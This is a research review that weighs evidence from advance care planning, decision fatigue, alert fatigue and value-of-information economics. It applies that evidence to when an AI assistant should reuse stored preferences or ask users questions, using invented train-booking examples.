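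*Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* considers 11 explanations, including that doctors ignored the nurses too easily and that the programme was too polite. A more worrying one is that improving individual decisions was the wrong way to improve these patients' experiences. SUPPORT is an imperfect test of standing instructions, since its patients were already in hospital and some could still speak for themselves. But it suggests that collecting a preference achieves little if the people who act don't use it.

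Detering and colleagues (2010) got a far better result in Australia. They randomly assigned 309 elderly hospital patients to usual care or to help with recording their wishes and choosing a surrogate. Staff followed the wishes of 86% of patients who had this help and 30% of those who didn't, according to a news report on the trial (Phend, 2010). Relatives of the patients who had help also reported less emotional trauma afterwards.

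Those percentages represent 25 of 29 people and 8 of 27, because they cover only the patients who died within six months. Staff had to both know and follow a patient's wishes for the case to count as a success, so a patient who had never told anyone what he wanted would count as a failure even if his care happened to suit him. The difference is still too large to be due to chance. But these patients gave their instructions in the hospital that treated them, only months before they died, so this was about as favourable a test as a standing instruction could get.

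### The argument that planning has failed

In *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (2021), the most prominent criticism of the practice, the American specialists Morrison, Meier and Arnold argue that advance care planning doesn't improve care at the end of life. They say that neither a 2018 review of 80 earlier reviews nor a 2020 review of 62 high-quality articles linked planning to care that matched patients' goals. They also cite five large trials with about 15,000 participants in total, most of them nursing home residents. None found a meaningful difference in patients' quality of life, their use of health care or the match between their care and their goals.

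Their explanation is that planning succeeds only if several conditions are all met. Patients must be able to say what they would want in imagined situations, and clinicians must be able to elicit these wishes and have them written down. The directive or surrogate must be available when the patient can no longer decide, and the patient's wishes must not have changed. The surrogate must choose as the patient would have chosen. Clinicians must read the document, discuss it with the surrogate and honour it, and the health system must provide the care.

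A long chain like this can fail often even when each step is fairly reliable. If each of the eight steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would work only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). The 90% is invented, and real steps surely aren't independent, but the calculation helps explain how a sensible idea could produce so little.

Morrison and colleagues also think planning can do harm. Hospitals put effort into forms that they could put into better care, and during the COVID-19 pandemic some overwhelmed hospitals followed written documents instead of talking to patients or surrogates. They would prefer that people appoint a trusted surrogate in advance and that clinicians get better at discussing real decisions when they arise. This would avoid asking people to imagine the future, but it relies on surrogates who are only moderately accurate and may not know it. In *I Wish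 I Knew*, a Swiss survey by Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), over 80% of people thought they knew their partner's wishes well, but the share who were right ranged from 35% to 81% depending on the question.

Of the five trials, the later trial by Halpern and others of preselected options on directive forms supports the argument less well than it seems to. Every group got a form, so the trial can't show whether having a directive is better than having none.

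### The replies

Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues defend planning in *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning*, a reply to an earlier editorial by Morrison. They say they are "at least as disappointed" as he is with the state of the science, but they reject his conclusion.

McMahan and colleagues, two of whom helped write the 2020 review that the critics cite, give a fuller answer. They describe the review's results as largely positive. Planning improved people's knowledge, their readiness to discuss their wishes and, in general, their satisfaction with care. It also reduced surrogates' distress, including anxiety, depression and grief, in almost every study that measured it. Patients often say that sparing their families is one of their main reasons for planning, so reducing this distress is a success by their own standard.

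Both sides agree, however, that trials rarely found that advance care planning brought care closer to patients' wishes. McMahan and colleagues blame the way this was measured. Researchers usually compared care with wishes afterwards from medical records, with no standard method, and couldn't ask the patients, many of whom could no longer speak for themselves. Planning did better in newer studies that asked patients directly whether they were getting the care they preferred. This is encouraging for planning as a conversation, but these patients could still say what they wanted, so they didn't yet need instructions recorded in advance.

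Defenders of planning are probably right that it helps families. But critics have the stronger case that an instruction given now doesn't reliably control a decision made years later, although poor measurement may be hiding some benefit.

### How stable are people's wishes?

An instruction given in advance can be followed exactly and still be wrong if the person has since changed their mind. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies with usable figures. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same over time, but even 75% stability would leave one preference in four out of date.

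A newer and less encouraging review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), covered 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of those studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences.

Much of the disagreement may come from how the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues counted anyone who changed at least once, and among the better studies, the share who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. If 15% of people gave a different answer each time a researcher asked, 15% would have changed after one repeat and 48% after four, even if many had gone back to their original answer. The older review therefore better indicates how likely a single recorded wish is to match the next answer, while the newer one shows how much people waver.

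Murali and colleagues found that broad goals were no more stable than preferences for specific treatments, so recording goals instead does not avoid this problem. A study by Etkind and colleagues (2020) of people recovering from acute illness suggests a reason. For each of six preferences, 61% to 86% of importance ratings stayed the same, but 82% of people changed which preference they ranked first. People mostly kept caring about the same things but changed their order of priority, which determines what they would choose in a trade-off.

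### Who changes, and after what?

In the nine studies in the newer review that checked, age and sex didn't predict whose preferences would change. How firm a preference is at the start seems to matter more. In one study, patients with no clear idea of where they wanted to die were the most likely to change their preference, and those who wanted to die at home were the least likely. Auriemma and colleagues found that refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it, and that preferences were more stable among better-educated people and those who had done some advance care planning. The newer review, however, found no clear sign that planning makes preferences more stable.

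Events can prompt a change too. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) followed 85 people in Granada for 18 months and found that 86% kept their preferences, but that illness and the death of a relative affected whether they did. In the studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who had recently been in hospital were likely to switch to wanting to die at home. Hopelessness was associated with a shift towards quality of life, and misunderstanding one's prognosis with a shift towards aggressive treatment. The older review, however, found no consistent effect of changes in health across the nine studies that examined them.

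van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, found hardly any change at all. They surveyed Dutch people with directives over six years, and about 97% of those who had been through an event such as an illness or a bereavement said their wishes were the same or stronger. These people had joined associations with strong views about the end of life, and the researchers asked whether their wishes had changed instead of comparing their answers over time. People can drift without noticing. Still, the study is a useful reminder that someone who cares enough to write an instruction may hold to it better than the average patient.

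### Three ways an instruction fails

Sometimes the person who wrote the instruction didn't foresee the situation. Clayton and colleagues note that directives and do-not-resuscitate forms leave out many of the situations that arise in dementia. Adding detail doesn't fully solve the problem. Morrison and colleagues complain that directives are often either too vague or too prescriptive to help. McMahan and colleagues illustrate planning at its best with an invented case, in which a woman with advanced cancer says she doesn't want to be "hooked up to machines like my mom was in the end". Her wish is clear enough when she is dying, but if she had a curable pneumonia and needed a ventilator for three days, somebody would have to guess what she meant.

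Other instructions fail because the person's wishes have changed. People often adapt to disabilities they once thought would be intolerable. AHRQ's *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* describes a study in which 50 people judged imagined states of poor health twice. Someone could rate a state worse than death the first time and better than death six months later. Dr Shulman worried that Georgette Malette, too, might have changed her mind about her card refusing blood, though he had no evidence that she had.

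Finally, the document may be missing or misread. Over the six years of the Dutch study, 58% of the members of one association and 72% of the other never discussed their directive with their GP. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, note that most patients in intensive care have no directive at all. When patients have stated their wishes, the record is often hard to find in their notes. In the unhappy version of the invented cancer case, the hospital can find only "Full Code", an instruction to attempt resuscitation, from a knee operation five years earlier. The patient did give that instruction, but she was healthy then and expected to recover.

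### PreCare, an AI assistant for advance care planning

In *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the instructions themselves. They watched advance care planning consultations at a hospital in Taiwan and interviewed people who had used an ordinary planning website. One user complained that if he wrote that quality of life mattered most to him and then chose aggressive resuscitation, the site would not point out the contradiction.

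PreCare is a website with three assistants built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. The first interviews users about their values and asks follow-up questions when an answer lacks detail. The second answers medical questions from material that doctors have checked. The third goes through the consequences of each choice, such as cost and the burden on carers, before the user decides.

Twelve people tried PreCare for an average of 40 minutes and rated its usability 80.6 out of 100, compared with a typical 68.2 for websites. Another 12 used it with and without the assistants, and 11 preferred having them. They wrote about four times as much with the assistants (358 words against 88). One participant decided to refuse every treatment after learning from an assistant that resuscitation fails more often than it succeeds. This participant thought they would probably have accepted every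 treatment if they had used only the version without the assistants.

Some users found the process too long. One didn't press the skip button because she felt bad about not replying to the website, and another said the follow-up questions left her stuck. The study was also small, and it measured how people felt about their decisions that day, not whether the decisions lasted or any doctor followed them. PreCare may well help people write better-informed instructions, and a newer model would probably hold a better conversation, but people could still change their minds later.

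### What an assistant could store

This evidence comes from patients, many of them close to death, so applying it to AI assistants is an inference. The biggest difference is that a directive matters only once nobody can ask the patient, whereas an assistant can usually ask its user. The assistant can therefore treat a stored preference as a starting point and drop it at the first sign of a problem. It can also search its own records, so it should lose fewer instructions than a hospital does, though it can still misread them. Keeping the user's exact words, with the date and the task, would help. For example, recording "Just get the cheapest, it's only a day trip" as "Prefers cheap travel" omits the user's reason for choosing the cheapest option.

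The safest preferences to reuse are probably firm, specific ones about choices that keep recurring in much the same form. These examples are invented.

| Stored instruction | New task | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| "Always an aisle seat" | Another train to Edinburgh | Reuse it |
| "Just get the cheapest", about a day trip | A train to a job interview | Ask, because the situation is different |
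| "No early trains", from March | The user has since booked the 6:10 three times | Ask whether it still applies |
| "Keep my savings somewhere safe" | The user mentions a new baby and wants to change pension | Ask, because the user's life has changed and the stakes are higher |

The passage of time alone is a weaker reason to ask. Among the 15 better studies in the newer review, neither the time between questions nor the length of follow-up clearly predicted how many people changed their preferences, though so few studies could easily miss an effect. HPCO's *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a summary of a 2025 review, notes that the evidence doesn't settle how often people should review their plans. There is therefore little evidence for having an assistant ask every user to reconfirm all their preferences every year.

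When a user first gives an instruction, an assistant could also ask how strictly to follow it. McMahan and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask whether a patient's wishes are a general guide or include some decisions the patient would never want changed. The assistant might ask the traveller, "Should I ever book an early train if it saves you a lot of money, or is that a firm no?"

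## Do repeated questions wear people down?

A standing instruction such as "no early trains" reduces the number of questions an assistant has to ask a traveller. But the assistant may still have to ask how firmly she means it, and will meet other choices that no instruction covers, and each question places some burden on her.

Most obviously, questions take time. The user has to read each one, think about it and reply, and the task may stop until she does. According to the decision fatigue hypothesis, making many decisions also lowers the quality of later ones, so her tenth answer of the afternoon would reflect what she wants less accurately than her first. Repeated questions may also lead to habituation, in which people answer prompts without paying attention to them, as many do with cookie notices.

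The problems people often call "fatigue" need different remedies. Rest should cure decision fatigue, but it won't help a user who has learned over several months that answering "yes" closes the box. A shorter question saves time but may be easier to answer without thinking.

### Judges before lunch

The most famous evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges, who heard 14 to 35 cases a day and stopped twice to eat. The judges granted about 65% of prisoners' requests at the start of the day. This share fell almost to zero before the first break, returned to about 65% after the judge had eaten, and then fell again.

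Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges refuse more often as they tire, because refusing leaves things as they are and takes less effort. Favourable rulings took longer on average (7.4 minutes, against 5.2 for refusals) and had longer written verdicts.

This explanation works only if the cases came up in no particular order, which critics soon questioned. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and prison staff, and learned that boards try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually go last. Prisoners without a lawyer succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. Danziger and colleagues replied that the trend remained after they accounted for legal representation. The critics' figures can't explain the whole drop, since even if a session began with only represented prisoners and ended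 with only unrepresented ones, the success rate would fall only from 35% to 15%.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, found a subtler problem by simulating a judge who never tires. The judge hears cases in random order, but has a rough time limit for each session and won't start a case that looks likely to overrun. Favourable rulings take longer, so the cases that still fit into the last few minutes before lunch are mostly refusals. Cases held over until after lunch are more likely to be favourable, which raises the success rate at the start of the next session. The simulated judge's rate of favourable rulings fell about as steeply as the real judges' rate.

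The simulation assumes that the judge can roughly tell how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about it in advance. Without that assumption, the simulated drop shrank to roughly 15%. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* goes further than Glöckner, arguing that the effect is too large to believe and that psychologists shouldn't teach or cite it. That is a little harsh, because the judges may have tired somewhat. But the study can't show how much they tired, and its famous number is almost certainly too high.

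### The theory behind the judges

Danziger and colleagues thought mental depletion might explain their result. Ego depletion is the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. In a typical experiment, half the participants do a task that demands self-control and the other half do an easier version. Everyone then does a second demanding task, and if the theory is right, the first group should do worse.

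Hundreds of studies seemed to support this. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, report that their own early meta-analysis found a medium effect of 0.62 standard deviations, but that another team's estimate was close to zero after correcting for bias in small studies.

Two large replications then failed to find a clear effect. In the first, 23 laboratories tested more than 2,100 people and found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations. The second, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found a difference of 0.06. Its data were four times more likely if depletion had no effect than if it had the effect the researchers expected. When they included people their rules had excluded, the difference rose to 0.08, which was statistically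 significant but still tiny.

Defenders of the theory blame the tasks used in the replications. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, points out that the first replication skipped a step in the original experiment, in which people get used to crossing out every "e" before the rules change. The second replication restored that step, but Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, object that some of its laboratories measured self-control by asking people to estimate things like the number of seeds in a watermelon.

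These are fair complaints, and Englert and Bertrams don't claim that ego depletion is real. But if specialists can't agree on a task that reliably depletes people, we can't use the theory to judge whether six questions about a train are too many.

### Prescriptions through the working day

Studies of doctors at work are relevant even if ego depletion is wrong, since people could make worse decisions late in the day for some other reason. *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (Linder and others, 2014) found that American primary care doctors prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections more often as a clinic session went on. The odds were 26% higher in the fourth hour than in the first. A prescription is often the easier choice, because it satisfies the patient and saves the doctor from explaining why antibiotics won't help.

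If that explanation is right, tired doctors should write fewer prescriptions when prescribing is the harder option. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, using 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian GPs. They predicted that tired GPs would prescribe more of three drug types that patients often request for immediate relief, and less of two preventive types that GPs have to remember and persuade patients to take.

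| Medicine | Prediction | Change in the odds after 15 more patients |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Up | Up 9% |
| Opioids | Up | No significant change |
| Benzodiazepines (sedatives) | Up | Down 6% |
| Statins | Down | Down 21% |
| Osteoporosis drugs | Down | Down 25% |

Three of the five predictions came true, and those three results held up in a second sample from 2000 to 2003. Benzodiazepine prescribing fell, contrary to the prediction, but that result did not hold up in the second sample. The changes are small in absolute terms. GPs prescribed antibiotics at 12.1% of consultations on average, and raising those odds by 9% gives about 13.0%. The same calculation for statins gives a fall from 3.6% to about 2.8%.

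Maier and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age and sex, among other things, but not for the time of day or the reason for the visit. People with chronic conditions may book the early appointments, while someone who wakes up with a sore throat takes whatever is left. A GP who is running late has less time to bring up cholesterol, and may skip it even if they aren't tired. The study is good evidence that prescribing changes during the day, but weaker evidence that making repeated decisions causes the change.

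The patterns also don't always repeat. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) analysed two million visits to Israeli army doctors and found no consistent trend in antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections. Sick leave fell from 12.4% of visits at 8 a.m. to 8.0% at 4 p.m. The paper attributes this to tired doctors choosing what suits the army, but soldiers who wake up ill presumably go to the doctor early, which could also explain the fall. Fatigue could have been used to explain a rise too, by arguing that tired doctors give in to patients.

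The effect of a heavy workload can be mistaken for fatigue, as a study of hospital doctors shows. Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, looked for days with at least one questionable event, such as a doctor prescribing two drugs that work against each other. These events became no more common as doctors worked more days in a row, but each extra patient on a doctor's list raised the odds of an event that day by about 11%. Most of this increase would occur even if doctors never tired, because if every patient carried the same risk, adding one would raise the odds by about 9%.

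### Nurses on a Swedish advice line

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) avoided most of these problems in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied nurses at 1177, a Swedish telephone medical advice line. After each call, the nurse rates how urgently the caller needs to see someone, on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately". A nurse takes about 21 calls in a typical six- to eight-hour shift, with only a few minutes between them.

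The researchers developed their methods on one set of calls, then registered their predictions and analysis rules with a journal before they could see a second set of 231,076 calls to 174 nurses. This matters because many patterns could pass for fatigue, and a researcher who looks at the data first can nearly always find one.

They predicted that tired nurses would save effort by relying on personal defaults, meaning the rating each nurse gave most often to a given type of call, such as chest pain. They also predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, since sending a caller to hospital is safer than asking ten more questions to rule something out.

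To test this, the researchers compared tired and fresh nurses taking the same kinds of calls. The morning and afternoon shifts overlap in the early afternoon, when the system assigns calls to nurses nearly at random. The morning nurses had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked about 36 minutes and taken about four. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after a break, using only busy stretches with at least five calls on each side.

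| Comparison | Prediction | Difference in the tired group | Times likelier if fatigue has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning and afternoon shifts | More use of personal defaults | Odds 7% higher | 67 |
| Morning and afternoon shifts | Higher urgency | 0.05 standard deviations higher | 22 |
| Before and after a break | More use of personal defaults | Odds 9% lower | 26 |
| Before and after a break | Higher urgency | 0.04 standard deviations lower | 48 |

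The last column contains Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. In every row, the data were over 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

These numbers are less decisive than they look. A Bayes factor depends on which effect sizes the rival hypothesis allows, and here it allowed almost any size, including absurdly large ones. When the true effect is small, the Bayes factor will favor "no effect" over a hypothesis that vague. For the second row, an ordinary one-sided test would give only about a 3% probability of a difference that large arising by chance.

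The sizes of the differences are better evidence. For urgency, the plausible difference in the shift comparison is between roughly zero and 0.10 standard deviations, and the upper end is about a seventh of a point on the five-point scale. Andersson and colleagues had designed the study to detect an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, half of what an earlier study of surgeons had reported. Six hours of calls may make nurses slightly more cautious, but few callers would notice.

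The Swedish study is limited because the researchers inferred tiredness from time at work rather than asking the nurses how tired they were. The nurses had software to guide them through each call, which may have steadied their judgement. An earlier study of a telephone helpline also found that nurses made more cautious decisions the longer it had been since their last break. The Swedish result deserves more weight because the researchers committed to their predictions in advance and had a better comparison group.

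### Why the clock misleads

A researcher who used time of day as a proxy for fatigue could easily have drawn the opposite conclusion from the Swedish data. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. The sample was large, and fatigue would have seemed a plausible explanation for the clear upward trend.

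But people who ring at midnight differ from people who ring at eight. Ordinary clinics have closed, and someone with a mild rash will probably wait until morning, while someone with chest pain won't. When Andersson and colleagues compared tired and fresh nurses who took calls during the same half-hours, nearly all of the difference disappeared.

A caller's place in the queue has the same weakness, because later calls also come at later hours. This weakens the prescribing studies despite their size, since even two million visits can produce a precise estimate of a misleading trend.

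### Answering questions about yourself

All of these people were professionals judging someone else's case. A nurse has to draw out a stranger's symptoms and work out what they mean, while a user asked whether she would rather save £20 or leave later only has to know which she prefers. That is usually less work, though some questions about preferences are painfully hard. So findings about nurses and judges, whatever they show, may not apply to her.

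Preference surveys come closer. Discrete choice experiments, like those that compared doctors' priorities with patients', ask people to make one choice after another. *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling* explains how to check such a survey for fatigue. Researchers give people the same kinds of choices early and late in the survey and compare how consistent the answers are. Later answers should be less consistent if people are tiring, and more consistent if they are learning what they want.

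Most of the results are reassuring:

- According to *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a study of Swedish beef buyers that gave each person 22 choices, Hess, Hensher and Daly looked for fatigue in five sets of survey data and didn't find it.
- *Seasonality Effects on Consumers Preferences Over Quality Attributes of Different Beef Products* (2019) cites a comparison of surveys with 5, 9 and 17 choices. People were about equally likely to respond to each, and no less sure of their answers in the longer ones.
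- *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) says that a typical survey of this kind has 5 to 10 choices, but that one team went up to 30. Bansak and others found such surveys reliable even with many choices, according to *What Catches the Eye?* (2026).

Answers can still shift a little. In *Balancing the rota*, nurses made 12 choices between work schedules for themselves. Their views on night shifts and pay stayed fairly stable, but their dislike of losing whole weekends grew stronger as they went on. They may have been getting tired, or discovering how much they cared about weekends, in which case their later answers were better.

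The main evidence that repeated questions do wear people down comes from a study of car buyers in Germany, cited by Danziger and colleagues. Buyers chose a car's features one after another and accepted the manufacturer's default more often later in the sequence, especially after choosing from long lists of alternatives. Preference surveys rarely show the same drift, perhaps because they usually have no default to accept. An assistant that asks a long series of questions with one answer already selected would be more like the car purchase than the survey.

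Survey volunteers have also set aside time to answer questions, so the questions don't interrupt other work. The surveys are good evidence that a dozen or so questions in one sitting don't ruin people's answers, but they can't show what happens when an assistant interrupts someone several times a day for a year.

### Clicking without reading

Drug alerts in hospitals provide a rough, unplanned test of whether repeated questions wear people down. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software may warn of an allergy or an interaction, and the doctor can override the warning. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and others (2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

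If the software warns about a drug interaction that the doctor already knows about and is monitoring, overriding the warning is the right response. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that doctors have stopped reading the warnings. Habituation would be a worry if doctors also dismissed the warnings that mattered.

Ancker and others (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested whether clinicians accept fewer alerts when they receive more of them. Among 112 primary care clinicians, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and it also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. But clinicians' response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time. This suggests that they ignored alerts because too many were useless, not simply because they had seen alerts before.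 The study was observational, so visits with many reminders may also have been more complicated in other ways.

People asked for their opinions can develop the same habit. *Meeting effectiveness and inclusiveness* (2023) describes software that asked users two questions after online meetings. Over time, fewer people answered, and a larger share of those who did gave four or five stars. When the researchers removed answers that took less than four seconds, the share of people giving top marks on both questions dropped by 14 percentage points. Some of those fast answers may have been sincere, since a good meeting takes little thought to rate. But fewer replies, quicker replies and higher marks together are what one would expect from people trying to dismiss the survey.

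The closest evidence for AI assistants comes from coding agents, which write and run software and often ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. As with override rates, this doesn't necessarily mean that users were worn down, because most of what a coding agent proposes is probably fine.

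Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, 5 of which would do damage. A careful user refuses those 5 and approves 95%. A user who refuses one in twenty at random, without reading the prompts, also approves about 95% but probably stops none of the harmful ones. The approval rate alone therefore can't show how much protection the prompts provide. To measure that, a researcher would have to know which requests were harmful, or plant a few harmful ones, and count how many each user refused. The approval rate does show that most prompts interrupted the user for an answer the agent could have predicted.

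### Which cost should limit how often an assistant asks?

Decision fatigue gives an assistant very little reason to hold back a useful question. The best study found almost no effect after a morning of difficult medical decisions, and surveys of people's own preferences mostly found no effect after a dozen or more choices. An assistant should stop asking questions when someone says she is tired, but there is no good evidence for a rule such as "no more than five questions a day".

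Time should ordinarily limit how many questions an assistant asks, because answering takes time even when the user isn't tired. A decision aid that adds a minute and a half to a consultation is well worth the time before surgery. But a user who spends 30 seconds on each of ten small questions every working day loses about 20 hours a year. A question can also delay the task for much longer than it takes to answer. If it arrives just after the user has gone to bed, she may need only ten seconds to reply, but the task still waits until morning.

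Habituation is probably a stronger reason to limit requests for confirmation than questions about preferences, although this is an inference from alerts and permission prompts. "Shall I go ahead?" nearly always gets a yes, so users can easily learn to agree without reading. "Would you rather save £20 or leave later?" has no automatic answer, so users have to read at least the question to reply. An assistant that recommends a train and waits for confirmation may therefore make users less likely to read a later request to delete a folder permanently. It would do better to book an exchangeable ticket, say what it assumed, and ask for confirmation only when the user might refuse.

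## How can one calculate whether a question is worth asking?

A question that takes the user half a minute to answer is worth asking if the improvement in the result is worth more to them than that half minute. The improvement is harder to estimate than the time, but health economists have worked on a very similar problem since the 1990s, and AI researchers have recently built agents that do the calculation before they ask.

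*A Method for Estimating the Cost-Effectiveness of Incorporating Patient Preferences* (Nease and Owens, 1994) starts from the fact that many clinical guidelines don't account for what the individual patient prefers. Finding out costs money (in 1994 it might have involved an interactive videodisc), so guideline writers need to know when adapting to patients' preferences is worth the expense.

### The value of treating people individually

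Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, call this gain the expected value of individualized care, or EVIC. It is the average gain from treating each person by their own preferences instead of treating all by the average:

EVIC = (average, across people, of the value of each person's best option) − (value of the single option that is best on average)

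"Value" here means net benefit, which is the health a treatment produces, converted into money, minus its cost. An economist calculates the first term by finding the best treatment for each patient and averaging the resulting values, and the second by averaging each treatment's value over all patients and picking the highest average. EVIC can't be negative, because each patient's best treatment is at least as good for that patient as the one that is best on average.

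Basu and Meltzer applied this to 65-year-old men with prostate cancer in the United States. They estimated that finding the treatment that is most cost-effective on average was worth $0.7 million a year, while choosing each man's treatment by his own preferences was worth about $70 million. The larger figure is a potential gain, calculated as if doctors would otherwise treat everyone alike. Some doctors already ask patients about their preferences, so Basu and Meltzer advise later researchers to account for existing practice.

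Nearly all of the gain disappears if the people choosing don't pay the difference in cost, probably because they then choose more expensive treatments even when their preference is worth less to them than the extra cost. Suppose a man slightly prefers a treatment that costs $10,000 more, and this preference is worth $1,000 to him. If he had to pay the difference, he would choose the cheaper treatment. If his insurer pays, he gains $1,000 and the people who pay premiums lose $10,000 in total. Enough choices like his would cancel the gains of men who benefit a lot from getting the treatment they prefer. An assistant that books business travel could have the same problem, because it asks the employee but the employer pays.

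A large EVIC doesn't show that asking would help. In *The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, van Gestel, Grutters and colleagues put the total EVIC for glaucoma treatment at €580 per patient. The facts doctors knew when they chose a treatment contributed very little to that total. A test that predicted how fast a patient's disease would progress could be worthwhile if it cost less than €130 per patient, but a doctor couldn't get that prediction by asking the patient.

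Van Gestel and colleagues consider EVIC most informative when it is close to zero, because treating everyone the same way then loses almost nothing. EVIC can be close to zero even when people differ. Espinoza, Manca and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Value of Heterogeneity for Cost-Effectiveness Subgroup Analysis* that dividing patients into groups adds no value if the same decision suits every group. Similarly, travellers may differ greatly in how much they hate changing trains, but an assistant has no reason to ask about this if the direct train is also the cheapest and fastest.

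### A worked example with two trains

Suppose that 70% of an assistant's users want the cheap 6:10 to Edinburgh and 30% want the 9:00. The ticket a user wants is worth 10 points to them, and the other ticket is worth nothing. (All these numbers are invented.)

If the assistant books the 6:10 for everyone without asking, users get an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points. Booking the 9:00 for everyone would give them 3. If it asks and everyone answers correctly, they all get 10. The question is worth up to 10 − 7 = 3 points, which is the EVIC of this choice. Three users in ten gain 10 points each, while the other seven answer a question that changes nothing for them.

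The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Average without asking | Average after asking | Worth of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers correctly | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 10 | 3 |
| The assistant is already 90% sure what this user wants | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Answers are right 80% of the time | 7 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 1 |
| Answers are right 70% of the time | 7 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0 |
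| The user can exchange a wrong ticket at a cost of 2 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 | 10 | 0.6 |

The assistant might be 90% sure because it knows which trains this user took before. The better it can guess, the less it gains by asking.

Answers may be wrong because people misunderstand the options, as patients often do. Suppose that 70 of 100 users want the 6:10 train, 30 want the 9:00, and each has an 80% chance of answering correctly. Of the 70, 56 would ask for the 6:10 and 14 would ask for the 9:00 by mistake. Of the 30, 24 would ask for the 9:00 and 6 would ask for the 6:10 by mistake. Most of the requests for the 9:00 (24 of 38) would be correct, so the assistant should believe them. It would then book the right ticket for 56 + 24 = 80 people.

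If only 70% of answers are right, 42 people ask for the 9:00, but 21 of them want the 6:10. The assistant does no better by booking the 9:00 for those 42 than by booking them the 6:10. At 60%, 46 people ask for the 9:00 and 28 of them want the 6:10, so the assistant should book the 6:10 whatever the answer, and the question is worth nothing.

In practice, asking would be worse than not asking, because an assistant can't reasonably ask people which train they want and then book the other one. If it followed their answers, only 60 of the 100 would get the right ticket, compared with 70 without asking. In this simple example, asking helps only if the answers are more reliable than the assistant's guess. An assistant that is 90% sure shouldn't ask a question that people answer correctly 80% of the time, though it could explain the options better and then ask.

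In the last row of the table, exchanging a wrong ticket loses the user 2 points, leaving 8 instead of 0. This assumes that the user notices the mistake. If only half of users do, a wrong ticket is worth an average of 4, acting without asking gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and the question is worth 1.8. Preference misdiagnosis often goes unnoticed, so the table's value of 0.6 for the question is probably too low for many real tasks.

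A question is worth asking only if its value exceeds the cost of asking it. Suppose each point is worth £1 and the user values her time at £20 an hour. Thirty seconds spent answering then costs her about 17p, so even the question worth 60p is worth asking if she is at her screen. It isn't worth asking if she has gone to bed and the fare will rise by £5 before she wakes up.

If people can be relied on to answer correctly, the assistant should ask when the chance that its guess is wrong, multiplied by the loss if it is wrong, exceeds the cost of asking. At 17p a question, it should ask about a £10 mistake unless it is more than about 98% sure of its guess, and about a mistake the user can fix for £2 unless it is more than about 92% sure. The 17p leaves out the annoyance of an interruption and the risk that the user gets used to clicking without reading, so the assistant should ask somewhat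 less often than these figures suggest.

### Agents that do the calculation

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, put the same reasoning into a general rule for AI agents:

net value of a question = (expected value of acting after the answer) − (value of acting now) − (cost of asking)

The agent thinks of several questions, calculates the net value of each, and asks the best one if its value is positive. Otherwise it acts. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that, under this kind of rule, the information in an answer can't outweigh the burden of asking unless it changes what the agent believes, what it is authorised to do, or how good a later action would be.

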